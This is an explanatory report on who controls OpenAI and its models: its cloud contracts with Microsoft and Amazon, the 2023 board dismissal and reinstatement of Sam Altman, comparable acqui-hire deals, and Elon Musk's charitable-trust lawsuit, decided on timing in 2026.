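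The disagreement was over the word "stateless". A language model normally keeps nothing between requests, so a program must send it all the relevant text each time. A stateful service stores earlier work, files and permissions, and supplies them to the model when an agent needs them. OpenAI and Amazon were developing such a service, the Stateful Runtime Environment, for Bedrock, Amazon's platform for using AI models.

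Microsoft and OpenAI said in a joint statement on 27 February that Azure remained the exclusive host for stateless APIs, so it would handle any stateless request to an OpenAI model that resulted from OpenAI's work with Amazon. They also said that Azure would continue to host OpenAI's own products, including Frontier, and that their contract had always allowed for partnerships like the one with Amazon.

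OpenAI thought its plan complied with these terms. Turner writes in *Microsoft, Amazon Clash Over OpenAI Cloud Rights* that OpenAI believed it could develop products with other companies as long as it did not offer them primarily as an API. It also denied that the Amazon service would be a back door to its stateless models. According to *OpenAI Tracks Agent States on AWS*, the runtime would be on Amazon's cloud, and the stateless requests it produced would go to Azure.

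Some people at Microsoft doubted that this could work. They reportedly thought the plan violated the "spirit, if not the letter" of the contract, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Microsoft Weighs Legal Action as OpenAI Deepens AWS Partnership*. "We know our contract, and we'll sue them if they breach it," an unnamed insider told the Financial Times in a comment that TechSpot repeated.

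OpenAI had a good argument if every model request went to Azure, because Microsoft would still be running the models and Amazon would supply only the memory and tools around them. Microsoft's objection would be much stronger if Amazon ran the models itself. A company can add memory to almost any API, so a broad exception for stateful services would have left little of Microsoft's exclusivity.

Microsoft never sued, so no judge had to decide. Both companies had reasons to avoid a lawsuit, which could have disrupted OpenAI's plans to go public and would have damaged a company in which Microsoft owned more than a quarter of the shares. On 27 April, two months after the Amazon partnership, Microsoft and OpenAI announced a new agreement that made the argument irrelevant by letting OpenAI offer all its products through any cloud provider. Amazon's chief executive said the same day that OpenAI's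 models would reach Bedrock within weeks, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI and Microsoft revise the terms of their AI partnership* (2026).

### The terms since April 2026

Under the terms announced by OpenAI (2026), Microsoft has a licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but OpenAI can now license the same technology to others. OpenAI's products will appear first on Azure unless Microsoft can't support them and chooses not to.

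| Date | Where OpenAI could run or sell its models | Microsoft's licence | What AGI would have ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | Azure as exclusive cloud | Technologies that OpenAI chose to license | Rights to later technology |
| January 2025 | Other clouds for new capacity, if Microsoft declined the work; API on Azure only | Models and infrastructure, for use in Microsoft's products, through 2030 | Rights to later models |
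| October 2025 | Any cloud for computing; API on Azure only, except for US national security customers | Exclusive; models and products through 2032, research through 2030 at the latest | Exclusivity, revenue share and research rights |
| April 2026 | Any cloud, with Azure normally first | Non-exclusive; models and products through 2032 | Nothing in the announced terms |

Microsoft no longer pays OpenAI any of its own AI revenue. OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft 20 per cent of its revenue through 2030, up to a limit. These payments never gave Microsoft any power over the weights, but they could have reached $135 billion if OpenAI had met its long-term revenue goals, according to Muppidi and Holmes in *OpenAI to Save $97 Billion Through 2030 in Latest Microsoft Deal*. The new limit is reportedly $38 billion, which OpenAI would reach after $190 billion of revenue.

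The revenue-share payments now continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison and Foley (2026), in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*, both take this phrase to mean that the AGI clause no longer applies. The phrase covers only those payments, but Microsoft's exclusivity had also ended, and its licence to models was already set to continue after AGI. Only its access to research methods could still depend on AGI, and the April announcement does not mention that access.

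Removing the clause makes the contract easier to predict. But if OpenAI builds a system it considers too dangerous to share, it can no longer end Microsoft's rights by declaring that it has reached AGI. It would have to rely on whatever safety conditions the licence still contains, and the companies have not published those.

### Nadella's account of Microsoft's position

After Altman's dismissal in 2023, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told the journalist Kara Swisher that if OpenAI disappeared the next day, Microsoft had "all the IP rights and all the capability" to continue. He added, "We are below them, above them, around them."

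His claim was plausible for the models that existed then, since Microsoft had the licence, the servers and engineers who knew how to run them. It was less convincing for future models. Nadella testified in Musk's lawsuit on 11 May 2026 that Microsoft had been outsourcing much of its core development and "taking a massive dependency on OpenAI", according to GeekWire. He had also feared that Altman and his colleagues would join a rival or start one, which would have been less of a worry if Microsoft could easily have replaced them.

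Musk's lawyer Steven Molo asked Nadella about the Swisher interview to suggest that Microsoft controlled OpenAI. Nadella answered that he had been talking about the technology (Courthouse News, *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*). The American Bazaar quotes him as saying that he wanted customers to know "they can count on us". The interview supports him, because he went straight on to describe Microsoft's work on software, tools and infrastructure. Nadella also testified that the agreements gave Microsoft rights to intellectual property but not control of the company (Waters, 2026, *Nadella’s Courtroom Defense Highlights Microsoft’s Deep Stake in OpenAI Amid Musk Lawsuit*).

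Musk's side argued that Microsoft's money and commercial demands had drawn OpenAI away from its charitable purpose, and that Microsoft had helped OpenAI's leaders breach it. The exhibits contain better evidence for this than the interview does. Mira Murati, then an OpenAI executive, testified that in 2022 Altman told her a $100 million revenue target was important for securing Microsoft's next investment. OpenAI responded by expanding its sales to businesses. Microsoft's executives also objected to candidates for OpenAI's new board in 2023, though Nadella said OpenAI had asked for their opinion and could have ignored it.

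Nadella was right that Microsoft could not give OpenAI orders, but his distinction between technology and control leaves out two sources of Microsoft's influence. Microsoft had a veto, which it used in 2025. It also supplied nearly all of OpenAI's computing and still owed it most of $10 billion, which made its requests hard to refuse.

OpenAI can now buy computing from Amazon and Google as well as Microsoft, and Microsoft has more to lose if the two fall out. At one point last winter, OpenAI's commitments made up 45 per cent of Microsoft's $625 billion backlog of cloud orders. *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) reported that OpenAI brought Microsoft $10 billion in revenue, about 11 per cent of its total, in the quarter that ended on 30 September 2026. Microsoft could still shut down the servers OpenAI rents from it, but it would be cutting off one of its largest customers, which could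 move much of its work elsewhere.

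## Why could OpenAI's board not make its dismissal of Sam Altman last?

Four directors on OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive on Friday 17 November 2023. They needed nobody's permission, and Microsoft had no vote. By the following Tuesday night they had agreed to take him back, and three of them were leaving the board.

### A majority of four

OpenAI was then a nonprofit that controlled a for-profit company. Its directors chose their own successors, since a nonprofit has no shareholders to vote them out. Microsoft and the other investors had invested in the company under an operating agreement that put the nonprofit's mission above "any obligation to generate a profit", as quoted by Not For Private Gain, a campaign against OpenAI's later restructuring. The directors therefore had a duty to the nonprofit's mission, not to the investors, even if a decision destroyed most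 of the company's value.

Three of the board's six directors worked at OpenAI: Altman, Greg Brockman, who was the company's president and chaired the board, and Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist. The other three came from outside the company. They were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University. When OpenAI (2023) announced the dismissal, it stressed that the outside directors held no shares in the company.

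The board had six members and a majority was four, so Altman's opponents needed every vote except his and Brockman's. On 16 November, according to *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field, 2026), all four signed a document that ended Altman's employment and made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. They also removed Altman and Brockman from the board. Halyard's directors could not have removed Omar from theirs, but at a nonprofit without shareholders the directors normally decide who sits on the board. OpenAI's board now had four members, so three votes were a majority.

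Much of what is known about the dismissal comes from Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Lawyers questioned the main participants under oath in 2025, and a jury heard the case in April and May 2026. Musk's side chose many of the published exhibits to support its own claims, so they are an incomplete record.

In his October 2025 deposition, Sutskever said he had been considering removing Altman for at least a year. He had not thought it feasible until several directors left in quick succession and the majority was no longer obviously friendly with Altman. The remaining six then deadlocked over replacements. Toner testified that she wanted a specialist in AI safety, while Altman generally proposed people from commercial start-ups (Heath 2026, *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams*). If Altman had gained two more allies on the board, four votes would no longer have been a majority.

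### The case against Altman

Sutskever set out his complaints in a 52-page memo, which accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". He sent it as a disappearing email to the three outside directors but not to Altman, because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear. Most or all of the screenshots in the memo came from Murati.

McCauley agreed under questioning that six incidents had contributed to the decision. Four of them concerned oversight of safety:

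- Altman had dragged his feet over adding a safety expert to the board.
- He had told the directors that the joint safety board with Microsoft had approved three enhancements to GPT-4. Toner later learned that it had approved only one, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*.
- He had not told them about the test of GPT-4 in India.
- He had allegedly said that OpenAI's legal department saw no need for the safety board to review a newer model, GPT-4 Turbo.

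The other two were Altman's failure to tell the board about the release of ChatGPT and an allegedly false claim that McCauley wanted Toner off the board. GeekWire reported that Toner and McCauley learned of the release from screenshots on Twitter. Toner testified that this didn't surprise her because she was used to the board not being very informed.

The directors had formal authority over a company they knew mainly through its executives, the weakness Aghion and Tirole's model describes. This weakness also affected the case against Altman. Sutskever had not checked Murati's stories with the other people in them, and said it hadn't occurred to him to do so. Two years later, he still did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the safety board. He said the dismissal process was rushed because the board was inexperienced.

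The accusations may still have been true. Murati repeated some of them under oath and testified that Altman was at times deceptive with her and others, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). Altman told the jury that he had not been trying to deceive the board and felt bad about the "misunderstandings", California Insider reported. But the directors were about to ask 770 employees to accept his sudden dismissal on the basis of a memo they were unwilling to share with them.

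### From Friday to Tuesday

On Friday 17 November, the board told Altman at noon Pacific time that he was dismissed, and published its statement immediately. Murati had known since the night before and had warned Nadella minutes earlier. The only reason in the statement was that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with the board, and it gave no examples. The statement also said Brockman would stay on as an employee, but he resigned within hours, as did Jakub Pachocki, a head of research, and several other researchers. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported from the trial that McCauley and other directors heard Altman and Brockman were phoning employees to tell them there had been "an evil coup". Sutskever had not expected the staff to feel strongly either way.

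On Saturday Nadella texted Altman that he had an idea, and by that evening Microsoft's lawyers had prepared the papers for a new subsidiary, Microsoft RAI Inc. They were ready to file them when the Washington state office opened on Monday. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, wrote that the company could then fund the subsidiary and support Altman "in whatever way is needed". Altman now had somewhere to take his colleagues, although the public did not know it.

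On Sunday the two sides negotiated over Altman's return. D'Angelo was looking for a new board that everyone could accept, but Altman told Murati that he and Nadella had rejected the proposal and needed to prepare a "plan b". By then Murati was working against the directors who had appointed her. She had rehired Altman and, when he asked, told him that D'Angelo knew. As interim chief executive, she could hire people but couldn't overrule the board on who ran the company. That night the directors replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming site Twitch, and told the staff that they stood by their decision.

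Nadella then prepared Microsoft for either side to win. He announced that Altman and Brockman were joining the company, and in the same message he promised to keep working with OpenAI and said he looked forward to getting to know Shear (Nadella (2023), in *A statement from Microsoft Chairman and CEO Satya Nadella*).

By Monday 20 November most of the staff had signed a letter to the board threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned and reinstated Altman and Brockman. They said Microsoft had assured them of jobs for everyone. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026), a Chinese account of a Bloomberg interview with Murati. Field puts the final number above 750, or about 97 per cent. Murati's name came first, and Sutskever signed too. Murati wrote to Microsoft's Kevin Scott that they were "close to having the board resign".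 D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner still had three of the four votes, so the board kept all its legal power after Sutskever changed his mind.

On Tuesday they bargained over who would replace the directors. Altman sent names to Microsoft's executives. Nadella rejected one candidate, and Scott gave another a "strong strong no". Altman eventually proposed D'Angelo, the former US Treasury secretary Larry Summers and the software executive Bret Taylor. Taylor would oversee an investigation into the dismissal. Smith worried that Summers was too unpredictable, but Altman asked his Microsoft contacts whether they could accept the proposal. OpenAI announced the deal that night. Sutskever, McCauley and Toner left the board, while Altman and Brockman got their jobs back but did not regain their board seats at first.

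### The call with Anthropic

During that weekend the directors also spoke to Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees had founded. Sutskever testified that the proposal was to merge the two companies and have Anthropic take over OpenAI's leadership. He remembered a call on Saturday or Sunday with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and its president, Daniela Amodei. They were excited about the idea but raised practical obstacles, and the talks ended quickly.

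Sutskever opposed a merger. He recalled that the other directors were much more supportive, Toner most of all, though he did not know which side had first approached the other. Toner publicly denied this after his deposition was released. Marketing AI Institute's *OpenAI’s Bombshell Deposition* quotes her as saying that she had not made the call happen and that the others did not support a merger. Her denial implies that there was a call, but the published testimony doesn't settle who arranged it or who supported a merger.

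A merger with Anthropic would have made practical sense for a board about to lose its staff, because Anthropic was one of the few companies whose employees could have taken over OpenAI's models. But it would also have left many of OpenAI's staff working for a competitor, which was what they feared most.

### Could the board have stopped the models?

The board had legal control over all five powers, within the limits of OpenAI's contracts with Microsoft, but almost no practical control. Sutskever probably had access to research systems, but the three outside directors depended on employees to carry out any instruction.

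If the directors had wanted to shut down ChatGPT on Monday, they would have had to ask Shear, who had been in the job for less than a day. He would have had to find engineers willing to do it when more than nine in ten employees were demanding that the board resign. They could instead have asked Microsoft, which ran the servers, but it had just offered those employees jobs. Even a complete shutdown at OpenAI would not have stopped the copies Microsoft was licensed to run for its own products.

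One cooperative administrator could have cut off Altman's and Brockman's access to the model weights by closing their accounts. But to keep the weights from everyone who might leave, the board would have had to lock out nearly the whole company, and staff who went to Microsoft would have found the current models there anyway.

Nobody in the published testimony describes a proposal to stop the models or restrict access to the weights, and the lawyers don't seem to have asked about one. The directors may have considered these steps privately. But their dispute was with a chief executive they did not trust, and they had not identified a model that was too dangerous to run. Murati told Altman that the directors did not want his "hand on agi", which suggests that they were worried about who would control future systems. Switching off ChatGPT would have done little about that, and it would have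 hurt millions of users and supported the executives' warning that the board was destroying the company.

### Why the staff's threat worked

Employees' first motive was loyalty to Altman. Brockman, Pachocki and the others who resigned on Friday did so before Microsoft had offered anyone a job, and Scott wrote that weekend that a "whole horde" of employees had promised to follow. But the letter is a poor measure of how many employees were loyal to him, because signing carried little risk once hundreds of colleagues had signed, and anyone who refused stood out. Murati signed first, even though she had given Altman a list of written complaints in 2022 and had supplied much of the evidence against him. She said she was trying to save the company, and *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle* (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026) reports her testimony that it was at "catastrophic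 risk of falling apart".

Employees also had a lot of money at stake. The investment firm Thrive Capital was preparing to lead a purchase of their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. The deal would let many of them sell shares for cash, and it would probably be cancelled if the company collapsed. OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, estimated during the crisis that paying employees for their equity would cost $25 billion, or $29 billion with Sutskever's vested shares. If the 770 current employees had held all of the $25 billion, they would have had an average of more than $32 million each, though the shares were very unevenly divided.

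Money can explain why so few people sided with the board, but it is a weaker explanation for the people who acted first. Brockman resigned while his fortune was at risk. Sutskever had about $4 billion in shares when he voted to dismiss Altman, and he testified that he was not concerned about losing them when he later changed his mind. He told the jury "it was a Hail Mary," according to Piedmont Exedra, and said he had reversed himself because he thought OpenAI would be destroyed.

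Microsoft's offer made the threat believable. Before it, employees who resigned would have given up valuable shares and had to look for new jobs, perhaps separately. With the offer, the team could move together to a company with enough computing power for its work, and Scott said publicly that Microsoft would match their pay. Microsoft's licence also meant that engineers who moved there could lawfully have kept working with OpenAI's existing models. If they had left for Google, they would have had to leave the weights behind and might have faced a lawsuit like xAI's against Li.

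It is less clear that Microsoft would have hired the team. The estimated $25 billion was almost twice what it had invested in OpenAI, and Nadella testified that hiring them was "definitely not my preferred thing". But he feared losing them to a rival, so the directors could not safely assume he was bluffing, and losing the staff to any employer would have left the board with the same problem. There is no published evidence that Nadella threatened to cut off OpenAI's computing, and he had little need to.

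The order of events suggests that Microsoft played a large part in the board's reversal. The board refused to reinstate Altman on Sunday, even though researchers had already resigned and the share sale was in doubt. It agreed to reinstate him two days after Microsoft's public offer. But this is only one case, and Sutskever switched sides in the same two days. Altman's texts also suggest that the directors were wavering before the offer, because he asked Murati why the directors had been saying all weekend that they wanted him back.

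The board's failure to explain itself made all of this worse. Employees had one vague sentence from people they barely knew, while Altman and Brockman could call them personally. Nadella got no clear answers from the directors either, Courthouse News reported, and he called the affair "amateur city". Murati could have told her colleagues that the complaints came partly from her, but she did not. Toner testified that Murati had been reluctant to serve as interim chief executive unless the board could "legitimize" its decision, and that she was waiting to see how things would turn out without realizing that the outcome largely depended on her.

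Toner has a point, but the board could have found this out beforehand. Its most avoidable mistake seems to have been telling Murati less than 24 hours before the announcement, apparently without a commitment from her to defend the decision. With the support of Murati and a few other senior people, the board might have kept enough of the staff to make Microsoft's offer much less dangerous. A fuller public statement might also have helped, though it would have exposed Murati and Sutskever as the sources, and Altman's texts show he was already worried the board might sue him.

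### The directors' defence

The directors justified acting suddenly by arguing that they could not investigate Altman openly while he ran the company. McCauley testified that they had real doubts about whether they could trust what he told them, and that a board like theirs needed honest information from management to do its job. If Sutskever was right that Altman would have made the discussions disappear, giving him notice might have ended the attempt to remove him. Altman had already tried to get D'Angelo off the board in April 2023, over a conflict of interest that, in Toner's view, did not meet the standard the directors had agreed on.

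David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, told the jury that a nonprofit board may properly dismiss a chief executive who isn't advancing the mission. He also said it should not tolerate one who released a model without a safety review and misled others about it. Musk's lawyers paid him $1,500 an hour, and he assumed their version of the facts was true.

After the dismissal, OpenAI's executives warned the directors that the company would be destroyed without Altman, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. Sutskever recalled that Toner replied, in effect, that destroying the company would be consistent with the mission. Her answer is defensible in principle, since the nonprofit existed to make AI benefit humanity, and its directors could reasonably conclude that no OpenAI was better than an untrustworthy one. But in November 2023, most of the staff would probably have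 gone on to do similar work at Microsoft, whose directors answer to shareholders and had no such mission. Sutskever could imagine extreme circumstances in which Toner would be right, but he thought the answer at that time was "definitely" no.

The directors settled on terms that kept D'Angelo on the board, kept Altman off it for a while and secured an outside investigation. They also showed every later board that it could lose the company if it dismissed Altman.

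### What the law firm found

The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review the dismissal. The firm interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI published a summary of the firm's findings on 8 March 2024, the same day Altman rejoined the board. WilmerHale concluded that the old board had acted within its broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. It attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust rather than to concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. It also found that the directors had acted quickly, without a full inquiry, without warning important stakeholders and without letting Altman respond. They had not expected the dismissal to destabilise the company, according to the firm.

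The finding about product safety and McCauley's testimony, which linked four of her six incidents to safety oversight, can both be right, although they seem to conflict. The directors distrusted what Altman told them about safety reviews, which is different from believing that a particular product was unsafe. That distrust still bore on safety, because a board that can't rely on reports about safety reviews has no good way of knowing whether the products are safe. The summary makes the dispute sound more like an ordinary management quarrel than her testimony does.

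Outsiders can't check how WilmerHale reached its conclusions, because OpenAI did not publish the full report. Shivon Zilis, a former OpenAI director and close associate of Musk, testified that her greatest concern was that the public never learned what had happened. McCauley doubted whether Taylor could be impartial, since Altman had previously proposed him for the board and Taylor, as she recalled, had mentioned his many connections to Altman. Sutskever said he had no reason to question the independence of Taylor or Summers. Still, Altman and Microsoft both had a say in choosing Taylor and Summers, who supervised the review. This makes the review's finding that the board had acted within its discretion more credible, since that finding suited neither Altman nor Microsoft.

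### When the staff leave and the model is licensed

In three later deals, a large company hired a start-up's leaders and licensed its technology without buying the start-up. These deals show what might have happened if OpenAI's staff had carried out their threat.

| Start-up | Who left | What the new employer could use | What stayed behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection, March 2024 | Two of its three founders and most of its roughly 70 staff, to Microsoft | Its models, under a licence | The company, its chatbot Pi and its own rights to the models |
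| Character.AI, August 2024 | Both founders and about 30 researchers, to Google | Its language model technology, under a non-exclusive licence | The app, its users and most of the staff |
| Windsurf, July 2025 | Its chief executive, a co-founder and about 40 others, to Google | Some of its technology, under a non-exclusive licence | The product, brand, customers and more than 200 staff |

When a team left, the ability to build the next model largely went with it. Inflection stopped competing to build the most advanced chatbots and began selling AI to businesses. Character.AI stopped training its own large models and relied more on other developers' models. In September 2024, Britain's competition authority decided that Microsoft's hiring of Inflection's team, along with the team's know-how, could count as a merger, but it cleared the deal.

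Departing staff did not take control of the existing products with them. Character.AI's users kept using the same app. Windsurf, which made a programming tool, was still valuable enough that the AI company Cognition agreed to buy it three days after Windsurf's leaders left for Google. The staff also could not simply take the technology with them, so part of what their new employers paid for was permission to use it. Google reportedly paid about $2.7 billion in the Character.AI deal and $2.4 billion in the Windsurf deal, and Microsoft about $650 million in the Inflection deal.

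The start-ups' boards could therefore demand payment before their leaders left. OpenAI's directors were in a weaker position because Microsoft already had its licence. If the staff had left, the nonprofit would still have owned ChatGPT, its name and the model weights, but would have had to hire several hundred skilled people quickly to keep them useful.

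## Can a founder hold a lab to its original purpose in court?

OpenAI's directors had a duty to the nonprofit's mission, but when they dismissed Altman in 2023, they could not keep him out. Just over three months later, Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and helped fund it, asked a California court to hold its leaders to that mission. He withdrew the suit in June 2024 and filed a new one in federal court that August, which went to trial in April 2026. Musk lost because he had sued too late, so the court never decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its purpose.

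### What binds a gift to a purpose

A donor who gives money for a particular purpose can bind a charity more tightly than its founding documents do. The gift creates a charitable trust, in which the charity holds the money but may use it only for that purpose. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Trusts*, a summary of American trust law that many judges follow, money given to a hospital for medical research creates a trust, but money for whatever the hospital needs does not.

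A private trust has named beneficiaries who can sue if someone misuses the money. A charity exists for the public, so the state attorney general normally sues on the public's behalf. In California, only the attorney general could sue until 1964, when the state's Supreme Court also allowed suits by trustees and others with a "special interest" in the trust. The court recognised that leaving all enforcement to the attorney general was impractical, but it wanted to protect charities from harassing lawsuits by the general public.

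The law is less clear on whether a donor has such an interest. In 2005, a California court let a foundation sue over a professorship in heart and chest surgery that it had funded at the University of California, Los Angeles. The foundation's contract said that the money would go to another medical school if the university broke the conditions. In a motion to end Musk's case before trial, OpenAI (2025) argued that the foundation could sue only because of that clause, and that Musk had kept no such right over his gifts. The 2012 Restatement lets donors who create a trust enforce it even without such a clause, but OpenAI said that no California court had adopted this change.

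OpenAI also argued that Musk was not legally its donor. He gave first through YC.org, a charity that collected money for OpenAI until OpenAI had its own tax-exempt status, and later through donor-advised funds at Vanguard and Fidelity. A donor to such a fund gets an immediate tax deduction, but the organization that runs the fund owns the money and may ignore the donor's advice about where to send it. OpenAI argued that Musk therefore had no legal interest in the money by the time it reached OpenAI.

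Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers rejected both arguments in January 2026 (FindLaw, *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*). She held that Musk could sue as the creator of the alleged trust, even though the money went through an intermediary, because the intermediary had passed it on as he advised. She reasoned that ruling otherwise would make a large share of charitable trusts harder to enforce. Her ruling does not bind other courts, so a donor to another lab might not get the same result.

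The judge left it to the trial to determine whether a trust existed. Musk said he had donated on the condition that OpenAI stay a nonprofit and be open source. OpenAI said he had only supported its general mission.

### The quarrel over control

In its founding certificate of December 2015, OpenAI said it would "seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable". The words "when applicable" gave its directors a lot of discretion over when to do so. In April 2020 OpenAI replaced "open source" in that sentence with "distribute".

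By 2017 the founders thought building AGI would take more money than they could raise from donors. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever seemed to favour adding a for-profit company. Musk was open to this but wanted to control the company, either through a majority stake or by attaching OpenAI to his car company, Tesla, which would serve "as its cash cow". Altman testified that one reason for starting OpenAI was the belief that no one person should control AGI, "no matter how good their intents are", according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

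Musk's lawyers later obtained private notes that Brockman kept during these negotiations. In September 2017 he wrote that this was "the only chance we have to get out from Elon". He also wrote that accepting Musk's terms would ruin "our ability to choose" and "the economics", and asked himself what would take him to $1 billion.

On 20 September Musk emailed the others to say he had had enough. They could leave and do something on their own or continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit, but he would not fund it until they firmly committed to staying. Otherwise, he wrote, he was a fool providing free money for their start-up. Altman replied the next day that he remained "enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!" Brockman sent a similar assurance through Shivon Zilis, who worked for Musk.

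After a meeting with Musk that November, Brockman wrote that they could not say they were committed to the nonprofit, because if they became a "b-corp", or benefit corporation, three months later, "then it was a lie". He also thought it would be "pretty morally bankrupt" to convert OpenAI without Musk. Gonzalez Rogers found that a jury could read these notes as evidence of an intention to deceive. In them he also worries about making a promise he might break. But in January 2018 he was still telling Musk that OpenAI would try its best to remain a nonprofit.

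Musk resigned from the board on 20 February 2018 and agreed to keep donating and advising. In March 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit company and moved all its employees and "substantially all" of its intellectual property to it. The nonprofit still controlled the company but would share in the remaining profits only after investors had received more than $250 billion.

### How much Musk gave

Reported totals for Musk's gifts range from $38 million to $45 million. The lowest figure comes from the payments that Gonzalez Rogers itemised in January 2026. Musk gave $5 million a quarter from 2016 until he stopped in 2017, and $12.7 million towards OpenAI's office rent between September 2016 and September 2020. If the total was $38 million, the quarterly payments came to about $25 million.

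Musk testified at the trial that he had given OpenAI $38 million, as *The humiliating cross-examination of Elon Musk* (Legum, 2026) reported. That was more than a quarter of the $133.2 million that OpenAI received in donations from 2016 to 2020. Higher figures came from Musk's side earlier in the case and were probably early estimates. His lawyer had said about $45 million, according to Fortune (2025), and The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit* still used $44 million after the verdict. Musk also gave four Tesla cars, which went to OpenAI employees, but they can't explain a gap of $6 million.

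### What Musk asked for

Musk and xAI began with 26 claims against OpenAI and its leaders. The judge dismissed many of them, and Musk dropped his fraud claims on 25 April 2026, two days before the trial began (AI Law Wiki, *Musk v Altman et al*). The jury heard two claims against OpenAI, Altman and Brockman, one for breach of charitable trust and one for unjust enrichment, which means keeping a benefit that in fairness belongs to someone else. Musk also accused Microsoft of helping them breach the trust.

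Musk wanted the court to undo OpenAI's October 2025 restructuring and, according to Axios' *Elon gets his day in trial against OpenAI* (2026), to remove Altman and Brockman. He also wanted it to order payments to OpenAI's nonprofit rather than to him. *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) gives the sum as $150 billion. Other reports say $134 billion, the amount of OpenAI's value that Musk's expert, C. Paul Wazzan, traced to Musk's donations. That is about $3,500 for every dollar Musk gave.

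These remedies could have given the nonprofit much more legal control over OpenAI's models, but practical control would have been harder to restore. Although a court can remove a chief executive, it can't order engineers to stay, and OpenAI's staff had already forced one board to take Altman back.

### The evidence on each side

Musk had good evidence that his co-founders had reassured him. When Altman asked him for $30 million over five years in 2015, Musk answered that they needed to discuss governance, because he didn't want to fund something that went in "the wrong direction". Weeks later, Altman wrote that he planned a "pure play" nonprofit, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* (2026). Musk also had the emails and notes from 2017. Reuters' *Musk lawsuit over OpenAI for-profit conversion can head to trial* (2026) reported that at a hearing in January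 2026, Gonzalez Rogers saw "plenty of evidence" that OpenAI's leaders had given assurances about the nonprofit structure.

When Altman told Microsoft about his commercial plans in March 2018, Kevin Scott wrote to colleagues there that he couldn't imagine OpenAI's donors had funded an open effort so that it could "go build a closed, for profit thing on its back". Musk's lawyer Steven Molo compared OpenAI to a museum whose gift shop had taken over and was selling the Picassos. By the time of the trial, Brockman's stake in OpenAI was worth about $30 billion.

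OpenAI said that it had never promised to stay a nonprofit forever, and that Musk had wanted a for-profit company too, as long as he controlled it. His Tesla proposal supports the second claim, since Tesla answers to shareholders, although he insisted during the talks that OpenAI remain a "philanthropic endeavor". OpenAI also said that it had spent his donations years ago, as intended, and that its nonprofit now held a stake worth roughly $200 billion. Musk had no written contract, and when Gonzalez Rogers asked why not, Musk's lawyer said that his client's relationship with Altman had been "built on trust".

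On this evidence, Musk seems to have had a stronger case that Altman and Brockman misled him than that his gifts created a trust. A donor has to attach a condition when giving the money, and Musk had made most of his payments before the assurances of September 2017. His 2015 message reads more like a worry about governance than a condition. But the nonprofit form was one of the main things the founders had agreed on, and a jury might have accepted that he gave on that basis.

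The safety of OpenAI's models was not at issue in the trial, and Gonzalez Rogers repeatedly stopped both sides from arguing about AI safety. Even a win for Musk would therefore have settled little about that part of the mission.

### Three years to sue

The law sets time limits on lawsuits because memories fade and other people make plans assuming a matter is closed. Musk had three years to sue for breach of a charitable trust, starting when he discovered the alleged wrong or should have discovered it. He filed the federal suit on 5 August 2024, so this claim was too late if the three years had started before August 2021. The judge applied a two-year limit to unjust enrichment, which made the cut-off for that claim August 2022.

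| Date | What Musk knew or did |
|---|---|
| 2017 | Began to suspect that his co-founders were tricking him, by his own testimony |
| August 2018 | Received draft terms for the for-profit company and did not reply |
| March 2019 | Received a draft of its announcement, and asked Altman to make clear that he had no financial interest in it |
| September 2020 | Wrote publicly that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft" |
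| August 2021 | Cut-off for the charitable trust claim |
| Late 2022 | Realised that there had been a breach, by his account, because of Microsoft's $10 billion deal |
| August 2024 | Filed the federal suit |

OpenAI argued that the time limit for suing had started to run by 2019 at the latest. Musk's side replied that the breach was not complete, or at least that he didn't know of it, until Microsoft's January 2023 investment removed the limits on investors' profits. Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) notes that the judge twice refused to dismiss the case as late, because whether it was late depended on disputed facts about what Musk knew.

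Musk's first suit, in February 2024, would probably not have helped him meet the filing deadline. Even if the court had counted back from that date, the cut-off for his trust claim would have been February 2021, five months after he wrote that Microsoft had captured OpenAI.

### A verdict about timing

On 18 May 2026, the nine jurors took less than two hours to decide unanimously that both claims were filed too late. They only had to find that the limitation period had started before the cut-off, not identify the exact day. They did not rule on OpenAI's defence that Musk had acted unfairly by trying to hire its staff for a rival business.

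The jury was advisory, so its verdict was a recommendation and Judge Gonzalez Rogers made the decision. She said she had always intended to accept the verdict, Michigan Public (2026) reported. She adopted the jury's finding as the court's own and dismissed the claims, including the one against Microsoft.

Musk called the result a "calendar technicality". William Savitt, OpenAI's lead trial lawyer, said that it was a substantive decision and that Musk had been saving his claims to use against a competitor. *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost*, by the law professors Murray and Andhov (2026), describes the verdict as "a statement about timing, not purpose". The jury rejected Musk's account of when he should have known about his claims, a central factual dispute, but made no finding about his motives or about whether OpenAI had kept to its purpose.

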